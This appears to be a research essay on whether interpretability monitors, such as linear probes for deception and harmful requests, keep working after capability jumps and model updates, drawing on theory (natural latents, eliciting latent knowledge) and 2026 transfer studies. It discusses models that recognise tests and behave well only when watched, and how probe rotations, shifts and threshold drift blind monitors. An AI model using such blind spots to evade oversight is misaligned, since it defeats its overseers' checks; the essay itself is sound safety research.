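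When a model puts an unchanged representation to a new use, an auditor may read the representation correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a weaker model might represent that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, while a stronger one might use the same representation to control when it behaves well. A probe for test awareness would give the same score in both. To find the difference, researchers would have to repeat the circuit analysis, or suppress the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

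### How much does a rotation matter?

The effect of a rotation on a linear probe is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the direction from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one, with length 1, and let δ be the distance between the two averages. The probe's weights *w* also have length 1 and originally point along *u*. If the concept's direction turns by an angle φ to *u*′, the gap between the average scores becomes

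*w* · (δ*u*′) = δ cos φ

Suppose the activations scatter around their averages equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ. The rotation then doesn't change the spread of the scores, so the separation between the classes falls from δ/σ to (δ/σ) cos φ. A rotation of 30 degrees, for example, leaves 87% of the separation.

A developer needs to know how many deceptive answers set off the alarm, even if the change and the AUC both look mild. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, and the average deceptive answer originally scores three standard deviations above the average honest one. The honest scores stay where they were, and the alarm goes off for 1% of honest answers.

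| Rotation | Separation left | AUC | Deceptive answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 87% | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 50% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 1% |

At 30 degrees the AUC has barely changed, but the probe misses 39% of deceptive answers, up from 25%. At 60 degrees the AUC of 0.86 might still look respectable in a report, but the probe misses four in five deceptive answers.

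The 87% figure assumes that the probe starts out pointing in the concept's own direction. A well-trained probe often points away from it, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and the probe has to avoid the noisy ones. If a probe starts 45 degrees from the concept and the concept turns another 30 degrees away, the probe keeps only cos 75° / cos 45°, or 37%, of its separation. The same turn towards the probe would increase the separation.

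If developers train a new model from a random start, a rotation of only 30 degrees would be surprising, because there is no reason to expect its internal coordinates to match the old model's. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, the size of the Gemma activations that Kumar studied, two random directions are almost always within a degree or two of a right angle. Copying a probe from the old model to the new one would be pointless unless researchers first worked out how the two sets of coordinates correspond. Small rotations are more plausible when a developer continues training an existing model, and researchers have begun to measure them.

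In a *shift*, further training adds the same vector *v* to every activation, so every score changes by the same amount, *w* · *v*. Suppose honest answers used to score between −4 and −2, deceptive ones between 1 and 3, and the alarm went off above 0. If every score falls by 4, honest answers land between −8 and −6 and deceptive ones between −3 and −1. The deceptive answers still all score higher than the honest ones, so the AUC stays at a perfect 1, but the alarm now misses every deceptive answer.

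A shift of this kind is fairly easy to notice and correct. If a probe normally fires on 1% of ordinary chats and stops firing altogether, its scores have shifted, and researchers can reset the threshold using ordinary chats from the new model. They can't detect the rotation in the table this way, because it leaves the honest scores unchanged. To detect a rotation, they need examples of the new model being deceptive. So the developer whose old lie detector gives low scores throughout should first check that it still produces its usual rate of false alarms. Passing this check would rule out a simple shift, but not a rotation.

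### Which premise do the critics deny?

Pope argues that good behaviour does carry over when capability jumps. He listed eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. He thinks ordinary engineering could fix the smaller problems. He suggested testing this by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance weakens the technique.

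But he makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability. Different network designs need different interpretability methods and probably contain different circuits. This is one reason he is sceptical of interpretability as an approach to alignment. So one of the main critics of the sharp left turn more or less grants that audit tools may stop working when a model's internal structure changes.

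If Pope is right, stale tools would not produce a common-cause failure. A jump might still make the audit much worse, but it would not make misalignment more likely, so the covariance between the two failures would be zero.

Beren Millidge, also an AI researcher, denies the same premise for a different reason. According to Byrnes, Millidge and Pope both argue that knowing what people want is usually easier than working out how to achieve it. For example, most people have a firm opinion about whether anyone should make a super-plague, even though they have no idea how to make one. A model that has learned such preferences could apply them to abilities it doesn't have yet. Byrnes replies that this works if the model is robustly motivated to follow the preferences, but that the dispute is over whether this motivation would survive repeated changes in the model's concepts. He leans towards pessimism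 but is far from certain.

By rating representation engineering favourably, Dung and Mai in effect deny that the tools fail. Some theories also hold that capable models tend to settle on the same concepts, and if these are right, the model's concepts may not change much.

A reader of Byrnes's essay raised a more practical objection, that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can fix problems as they appear. Byrnes answers that the transition he has in mind needn't be sudden. He would bet that it will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, but he expects developers to waste that time.

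Gradual change makes it easier to keep tools current if researchers keep refitting them. Suppose each of six updates rotates a concept's representation by 10 degrees in the same direction. A probe fitted just before any one update would keep 98% of its separation after it, so the loss would seem too small to worry about. But a probe last fitted before the first update would end up 60 degrees off and lose half its separation.

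### Does faster progress mean the concepts are changing?

Recent measurements might seem to support the argument. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at the evaluation group METR, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

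The acceleration may have fairly ordinary causes. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two years of research produced results all at once, and that OpenAI then had spare computing power to use. The size of the change is also somewhat uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

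The recent acceleration in pretraining loss, even if real, is not the same as a capability jump. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. Two broader capability measures also show no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a later METR note.

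A model's loss can fall without any reorganisation of its concepts, because the model may know more facts or apply the same concepts more accurately. Its representations can also change while its loss stays the same. If training rotated all of the model's activations and adjusted the weights to match, the outputs and loss would be identical, but a probe would be useless if the direction it was trained to read had turned by 90 degrees. Researchers therefore have to compare the representations themselves to find out whether concepts have changed.

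Pachocki, the chief scientist of a company that builds these models, expects trouble from further progress. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76. As models reach 0.68 to 0.70, he expects today's main forms of alignment auditing to get worse and models to recognise tests more often, so both kinds of check would weaken together. He doesn't say which audits he means. He also calls for a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning, so he may be thinking mainly of that monitoring rather than of probes or feature dictionaries.

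Even if concepts changed no more between models than they do now, faster progress would leave researchers less time to update their tools. gw estimates that five or six months separated the model at the start of OpenAI's acceleration from GPT-6.2. In a gap like that, researchers would have to collect new examples of deception, refit their probes and test them. If they haven't finished when the developer puts the next model to work, the developer will be relying on outdated tools until they do.

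## Are there reasons to expect a model's concepts to survive the jump?

If a model keeps its old concepts after a jump in capability, its developer can probably keep using the old audit tools, or at least adjust them. Some theorists expect the important concepts to survive, because any system that predicts the world well has to track the same things. Others worry that a model may lose an old concept as its picture of the world improves, or that auditors will mistake something else for that concept.

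### When one mind's concepts must appear in another's

Two people with very different theories of heat can still agree on the temperature of a room. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when this kind of agreement must occur. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same environment. Each agent explains its observations with *latent variables*, which are quantities it infers rather than observes. These variables represent concepts in the mathematics.

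Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two sets of observations and Λ a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂) are both close to zero, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

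Suppose a room is at either 18 or 20 degrees, with equal probability, and the thermometers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. *X*₁ is 25 readings from one end of the room and *X*₂ is 25 readings from the other. Once the temperature is known, the readings at one end don't help predict the readings at the other, so temperature satisfies mediation. A guess based on a single reading would be wrong about 31% of the time, but a guess based on the average of 25 readings would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Either set therefore leaves at most 0.054 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, down from one bit. Temperature is very nearly redundant, so it is approximately a natural latent.

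Now suppose that Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob uses some other latent variable. The theorem assumes that they assign the same probabilities to the readings and that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must then determine it. This is because Bob's latent has to capture whatever the two sets of readings have in common, which includes the temperature, since each set reveals it. In the approximate version, the errors add up to at most 2 × 0.054, or about 0.11 bits in this example. Even if Bob thinks only about molecular energy, anyone who knew the value of his latent could work out Alice's temperature almost with certainty.

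Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use either set of raw readings, *X*₁ or *X*₂, as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from each set alone, which is the redundancy condition. A concept such as "the third thermometer in the first set is faulty" fails this condition because the second set contains no information about the fault. Bob can explain everything the two sets share without representing the fault.

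The converse also shows that the guarantee may be of little use to an auditor. If Bob stores the raw readings, his latent determines the temperature but doesn't represent it separately, so an auditor would have to average the readings. So even if the theorem applies to a new model, a linear probe may be unable to read the concept, and there is even less reason to expect last year's probe to work. Wentworth and Lorell do expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything the observations share. They offer this as an intuition, without proof.

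It isn't clear that deception is a natural latent. To be one, it would have to be recoverable from each of two separate sets of observations, but the reply from the model that answered 491 didn't show whether it meant to mislead. In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, one reader noted that people often care about things that ordinary observations don't come close to determining.

### Do a weaker and a stronger model agree enough?

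The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they may disagree about everything else. A weaker and a stronger model might meet this condition for thermometer readings, which the weaker one may already predict about as well as anyone can, but they can't meet it everywhere. OpenAI's newer models have lower pretraining loss, for instance, so they make different predictions about the same code. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply in the subjects where the stronger model has improved, which is where an auditor most needs it.

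Approximate agreement would be enough for most purposes. As one reader of the paper pointed out, it would mean that even a superintelligence must have some counterpart to human concepts wherever it predicts only slightly better than people do. But Wentworth and Lorell had already found a counterexample, which they describe in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a channel. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, yet their latents differ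 by a million bits.

Some readers doubted that two models trained on similar text would ever disagree in this way. Another compared the example to a short paper reporting a decisive experiment, after which researchers reasonably divide up their subject differently. A model that discovers a better theory during a capability jump would have the same reason to change its concepts, so the counterexample seems relevant even if most pairs of models are nothing like Alice and Bob.

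Wentworth and Lorell have a partial repair. They construct the latents by resampling each variable given the others, which lets them limit how far two agents' latents diverge, but the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* also covers latents that break into smaller pieces, which would help with a concept that splits during a jump. But its guarantee is weaker, since recovering one of Alice's pieces may take several of Bob's.

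Nobody has shown that large language models meet the conditions of either theory. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, one of the two researchers replied that anyone trying to apply natural latents directly to language models is probably deeply confused. The theory gives a reason to expect some concepts to survive a jump, but an auditor can't yet use it to identify which ones.

### Are networks converging on one picture of the world?

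Another, more empirical argument for stable concepts comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are like those shadows, and networks that learn from enough of them come to represent the underlying reality in similar ways.

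To measure how similar two networks are, Huh and colleagues give both the same inputs. For each input, they list the *k* inputs with the closest representations in each network, then calculate the fraction of entries the two lists share. The alignment score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. If the lists have ten entries and share three on average, the score is 0.3. With lists of the same length and a pool of 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Because the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, it can compare networks with different coordinates or numbers of dimensions.

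Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared language models with vision models using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its nearest neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's nearest neighbours for the corresponding image. However, the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

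Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. All three would make highly capable models more alike, so an auditor could hope that each jump changes the concepts less than the one before. But the argument only covers systems that have to do many tasks well. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also mention that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce some of the convergence by itself.

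Later work disputes how much models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores tend to rise as networks get deeper or wider, even when their representations have not become more alike. When they corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the scores that arise by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

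The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that it can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis requires a very strict kind of agreement, while neighbour lists are evidence for one of the weakest kinds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to.

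For an auditor, it matters more *where* in the network the similarity is. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity was concentrated in the early processing of the input and did not extend to the computations that turn the input into a decision. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a common measure of overall geometry. Network size inflates CKA, however, so that comparison may be less striking than it looks. But if models share mainly the early processing of the input, their similarity is of little help in finding deception, which is presumably part of how a model decides what to say.

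### Similar on average

Even a very high similarity score would not show that two models share a particular concept. Suppose each model has 100 independent features that all vary equally. The models share 99 of them, but the old model's feature for deception has no counterpart in the new model. The CKA between the models would be 0.99, and it would be the same whichever feature was missing. A safety-relevant concept is usually a tiny part of what a model represents, so its loss has almost no effect on an average over all the features.

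The choice of inputs makes this worse. Wikipedia captions differ mainly in subject matter, so the nearest neighbours of a caption about a bridge will be other captions about bridges. Two models could give every caption the same neighbours and still represent lies completely differently, because none of the captions is a lie. To learn anything about deception, researchers would have to compare the models on inputs that differ in honesty and little else.

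This problem also has a philosophical version. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between networks can be a spurious correlation unless researchers have a criterion for what a representation is about. It recommends studying what a representation does in a task.

Neighbour lists and CKA also stay the same if all of a model's activations rotate together, and such a rotation can make an old probe useless. Still, a high score suggests that researchers might be able to work out the rotation and correct for it.

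### How a concept can lose its meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a less reassuring example involving temperature. A hypothetical agent understands classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything, and it can't make plans until it finds a replacement. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

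Better theories often keep the useful concepts of older ones as approximations. People who learn quantum physics still use thermometers, for example, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps explain why the concept of temperature would survive. But the agent's goal depends on a definition in terms of atoms, and that definition fails even if the concept survives. A probe has the same weakness, because the activations it reads may represent something else in the next model.

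De Blanc's solution is to build a map from the new ontology to the old one. In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program searches for a map that can be used to predict, from either version of the corridor, where the agent's moves lead and what it sees in the other. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the new middle position was split about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal therefore became to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

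This is encouraging, but the two corridors are almost identical. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also requires knowing how both models of the world work, which is what an auditor of a new language model is trying to find out.

### Reporting the truth, or what people would believe

Even if the new model has a good counterpart of the old concept, auditors may mistake something else for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could happen without anyone noticing. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to get a model to report what it knows.

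*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the theft internally. So the developer trains a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

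People can only supply training answers for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A *direct translator* finds the AI's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
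|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters agree on every case that people can check, because in those cases what people believe is true. More training data of the same kind would not separate them, and neither would a test on examples held back from training. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator does slightly better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

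A probe trained on checked examples has the same ambiguity. If researchers train one to detect false statements, the labels fit both "this is false" and "people would consider this false", so the probe may have learned either. The difference hardly matters as long as the model has little knowledge that people lack. But a much more capable model might detect an error in an argument that every expert accepts, and still output to its users that the argument is sound. The probe would flag that statement if it had learned to read what the model represents as true, but not if it had learned to read what people would believe.

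A capability jump may also make training more likely to produce a human simulator than a direct translator. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and at first the direct translator may be simpler, since it doesn't have to imitate a person's reasoning. But it has to connect human concepts to the AI's, and Christiano and colleagues argue that this can become arbitrarily complicated as the AI's model of the world grows. For example, to count the people in a room, it might have to get from quantum fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects. A human simulator stays about as complicated as a human, so it could become the simpler solution.

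They tried many ways to rule out the human simulator. For instance, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the results truthfully. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer clever enough to think of every trick a person could invent. That reporter might still give wrong answers if the AI used a trick that depends on physics nobody understands. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from the video alone. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get round this too, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video.

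These arguments identify possible failures without showing that they are likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, and they say that current models may well use mostly human concepts. A linear probe is also far too simple to simulate a person, so it could read human beliefs only if the model already represented them in a suitable form. Unfortunately, that seems quite likely for language models, which learn to predict what people write.

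### What a transfer experiment should find

To test these ideas, researchers could match the activations of a weaker and a stronger model on ordinary text, then use the match to transfer a probe trained on the weaker model to the stronger one. They could compare the transferred probe with a new one trained directly on the stronger model.

If the theory of natural latents applies, the stronger model should still contain the information about any concept that several separate observations reveal, at least where the two models make the same predictions. A sufficiently flexible new probe should recover that information. The most information should be lost in subjects where the stronger model's predictions have changed most. The old probe's failure would not be evidence against the theory, because the theory does not cover where or how a model stores a concept.

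The Platonic hypothesis predicts that probes should carry over better between two strong models than between two weak ones. If Gröger and colleagues are right that models converge only on which inputs are close together, a linear probe may carry over poorly, because it depends on directions across the whole space. Classifying each new activation by the labels of its nearest neighbours might work better.

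De Blanc's example suggests that failures will be uneven. Most concepts might carry over well, but any that relied on a part of the old world model the new one has replaced would be hard to recover, even with a new probe.

If Christiano and colleagues are right, a probe should give good results on every case people can check, however it works. Good transfer might even be a slightly bad sign. They note that a human simulator works with many more possible AIs than a direct translator does, because it needs only the observations and not the details of how a particular AI represents the world. If models are most alike in how they process their input, as *Convergence Without Understanding* found, the readings that transfer best may be the ones that leave out what the model has inferred beyond that input.

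A more informative experiment would therefore include cases where people are confidently wrong and the researchers know it. For example, they could use mathematical arguments that experts would accept but in which a computer check has found an error, and test whether the probe's output matches the experts' judgment or the computer's result. They would first need evidence that the model had detected the error, since a probe can't be expected to find information that isn't in the model's representations.

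## Do probes keep working after a model is updated?

Probes often keep working if the developer built the new model by further training the old one, so that it started with the same internal coordinates. In 2026 several researchers tested this by fitting a probe to one model and running it unchanged on that model's descendants. The probes usually still ranked dangerous cases above harmless ones, though some failed badly. Their alarm thresholds were much less reliable than their rankings.

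### Twelve kinds of update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, distinguishing high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones, and distinguishing requests that a model should refuse from requests that only sound dangerous.

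Duan then changed the models in twelve ways. Five used *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven used *fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, to teach the model to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests, or remove personal information from text. All seven used LoRA, which saves resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones alone. In three of the seven, Duan merged the added weights into the originals, and in one, called QLoRA, the model was already quantised.

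Each test combined one model, one job, one update, one of six layers and one of five probes trained on different samples of the data. Duan completed 2,520 tests. He counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (all five forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
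| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation did little harm to the probes, probably because it is designed to preserve a model's outputs, which seems to keep its activations similar too. Fine-tuning is not designed to do this. Merging the added weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning came from the change in the weights and not from how the model was run.

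The averages combine probes that differed widely. Over all updates, the probe for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusals. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 big drops, so fine-tuning must have caused a big drop in at least 82% of the cells that paired it with the personal information probe. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property, and that a model may store it in directions where activations vary little and training can easily displace it. Two of the seven fine-tuning runs also trained the model to handle personal information differently.

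However, training a model to change a behaviour doesn't always spoil the probe for that behaviour. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even after fine-tuning on refusals, but the same safety training damaged many of the probes for harmful requests. This is a small-scale example of a common cause, since a developer's attempt to improve behaviour also weakened a tool for checking it.

In all four jobs, the probe classifies the user's prompt, whereas a lie detector has to read the model while it answers. In a check on 12 cells, probes that read the response lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. A lie detector may therefore be more fragile than the main results suggest, although 12 cells are too few to say by how much.

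### Moving the activations back

A stale probe is easier to repair if the information it used is still in the model. To check whether that information remained, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen ones had lost.

Training new probes requires new activations for labelled examples, but there is a cheaper repair that needs no labels. In *label-free realignment*, researchers run the same ordinary prompts through the old model and the new one. This gives a pair of activations for each prompt *x*: *h*(*x*) from the old model and *h*′(*x*) from the new. They then look for a matrix *A* that turns the new activations back into the old ones:

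*A* *h*′(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*)

The old probe is then applied to *A* *h*′ instead of *h*′. Suppose an update only swapped two of the numbers in every activation, and the old probe used only the first of them. On the new model, it would use the wrong number. Fitting the matrix corrects this without labels for which prompts are harmful. Across many prompts, the new second number always equals the old first one, so the fitted matrix swaps them back and the probe works again.

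Realignment is equivalent to changing the probe's direction. Applying the old weights *w* to the mapped activations *A* *h*′ gives the same result as applying the weights *A*ᵀ*w* to the new activations *h*′, because *w* · (*A* *h*′) = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h*′.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 were stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all 111. The criterion for repair was fairly lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were nearly complete. The privacy probes, for example, had an AUC of about 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. Using random rotations, or fitting the matrix to mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes much worse, so the procedure's flexibility alone does not explain its success.

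These results show that fine-tuning moved the signal without erasing it. A developer who keeps a copy of the old model may therefore need only a few unlabelled prompts to update an old probe.

Realignment maps each activation to where the old model would have put it, though, so it can't accurately carry over anything the old model didn't represent. If a new model had a form of deception for which its predecessor had no concept, the matrix would have to drop it or express it in terms of something else. Duan's updates were small enough that this problem probably didn't arise.

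### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much smaller losses after arguably larger changes. The study began with four *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The developer of each base model had used *instruction tuning* to turn it into a chat model. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used *distillation* to turn the same base model into a reasoning model, fine-tuning it on about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model.

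Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. The study also measured how far the *safety direction*, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor model.

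| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 35° | −0.003 | 34° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35° | −0.011 | 24° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31° | +0.003 | 17° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 31° | +0.010 | 17° | +0.006 |

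The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but this had little effect on the probes. If the separation between safe and unsafe prompts had shrunk in proportion to the cosine of the rotation angle, the frozen probes would have kept 82 to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models. They kept 88 to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. In the instruction-tuned models, the probes did not consistently keep more separation than the cosine predicts.

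Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they turned by about as much as the safety direction. So an auditor who measures a large angle between the old and new directions can't conclude that a probe has failed, and has to test the probe itself.

A probe might also keep working on a successor model mainly because it reacts to alarming words in the prompt, which are the same for every model. To test this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the prompt text alone. Its best AUC on XSTest was 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes, so the probes were detecting more than the words. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, with an advantage of only 0.03 for Llama.

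At their default threshold, the probes flagged many OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign: 29 to 42% on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions on the base models. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts on OR-Bench.

### The ranking holds but the alarm drifts

A probe's alarm threshold can stop working even if the probe still ranks prompts in the same order, for example when every score shifts by the same amount. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of benign ones, froze both the probes and their thresholds, and tested them on 16 public model updates. They repeated two of the updates on another dataset, for a total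 of 18 cases.

The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The false-alarm rate rose most when Mistral-7B went from base model to chat model, from 1% to 15% of benign prompts. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79% of harmful prompts, because nearly all the scores had moved up.

The one case in the other direction is more worrying. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This probe and the other 17 would all have met Duan's criteria. However, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their usual rate, so a developer who counted them would have noticed a problem.

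Safety training again had a particularly strong effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on different kinds of data for the same number of steps. On a logarithmic scale, the false-alarm rate was 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target after training on safety data as after training on general instructions. The probes mostly became too sensitive, which is safer than failing to raise alarms, but an operator who gets fifteen times the usual number of alarms may start to ignore them.

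Resetting the probe's threshold using stored benign prompts brought false alarms back to within 2% of the target rate in all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it. It did not always restore the detection rate, however. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

Realignment was a poor substitute for this step. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the matrix. With ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with a pure rotation it was off by that much in 13 of 27. They also describe a concurrent study of the post-training stages of two other models, in which realignment closed much of the gap to a newly trained probe but sometimes did worse than keeping the old probe unchanged. Duan's 111 repairs concern the ranking, so a developer who realigns a probe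 still needs to check its threshold.

### Why did one study find so much more damage?

Duan found large drops in nearly half of the fine-tuned cells, while neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim found any in their main comparisons. Update size can't explain the difference, because distillation on 800,000 samples should change a model more than a small LoRA run.

The two studies' results differ partly because their probes were looking for different things. They largely agree on XSTest, the prompts both studies used, where Duan's refusal probes had a median loss of only 0.005. Duan's probes for personal information lost the most, and Tsatsos had no probe for that.

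This can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's probes for harmful requests often failed on the WildGuardMix dataset, while Shire and Kim used the same dataset and saw almost no loss of AUC. The way they handled layers probably matters. Shire and Kim picked the best layer for each probe, as Tsatsos did, whereas Duan counted six fixed layers equally, including poor ones. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, they found AUC losses of up to 0.106.

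Duan's probes also use only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. A model prepares its answer at the last token, and later training may change that preparation more than it changes how the model processes the prompt.

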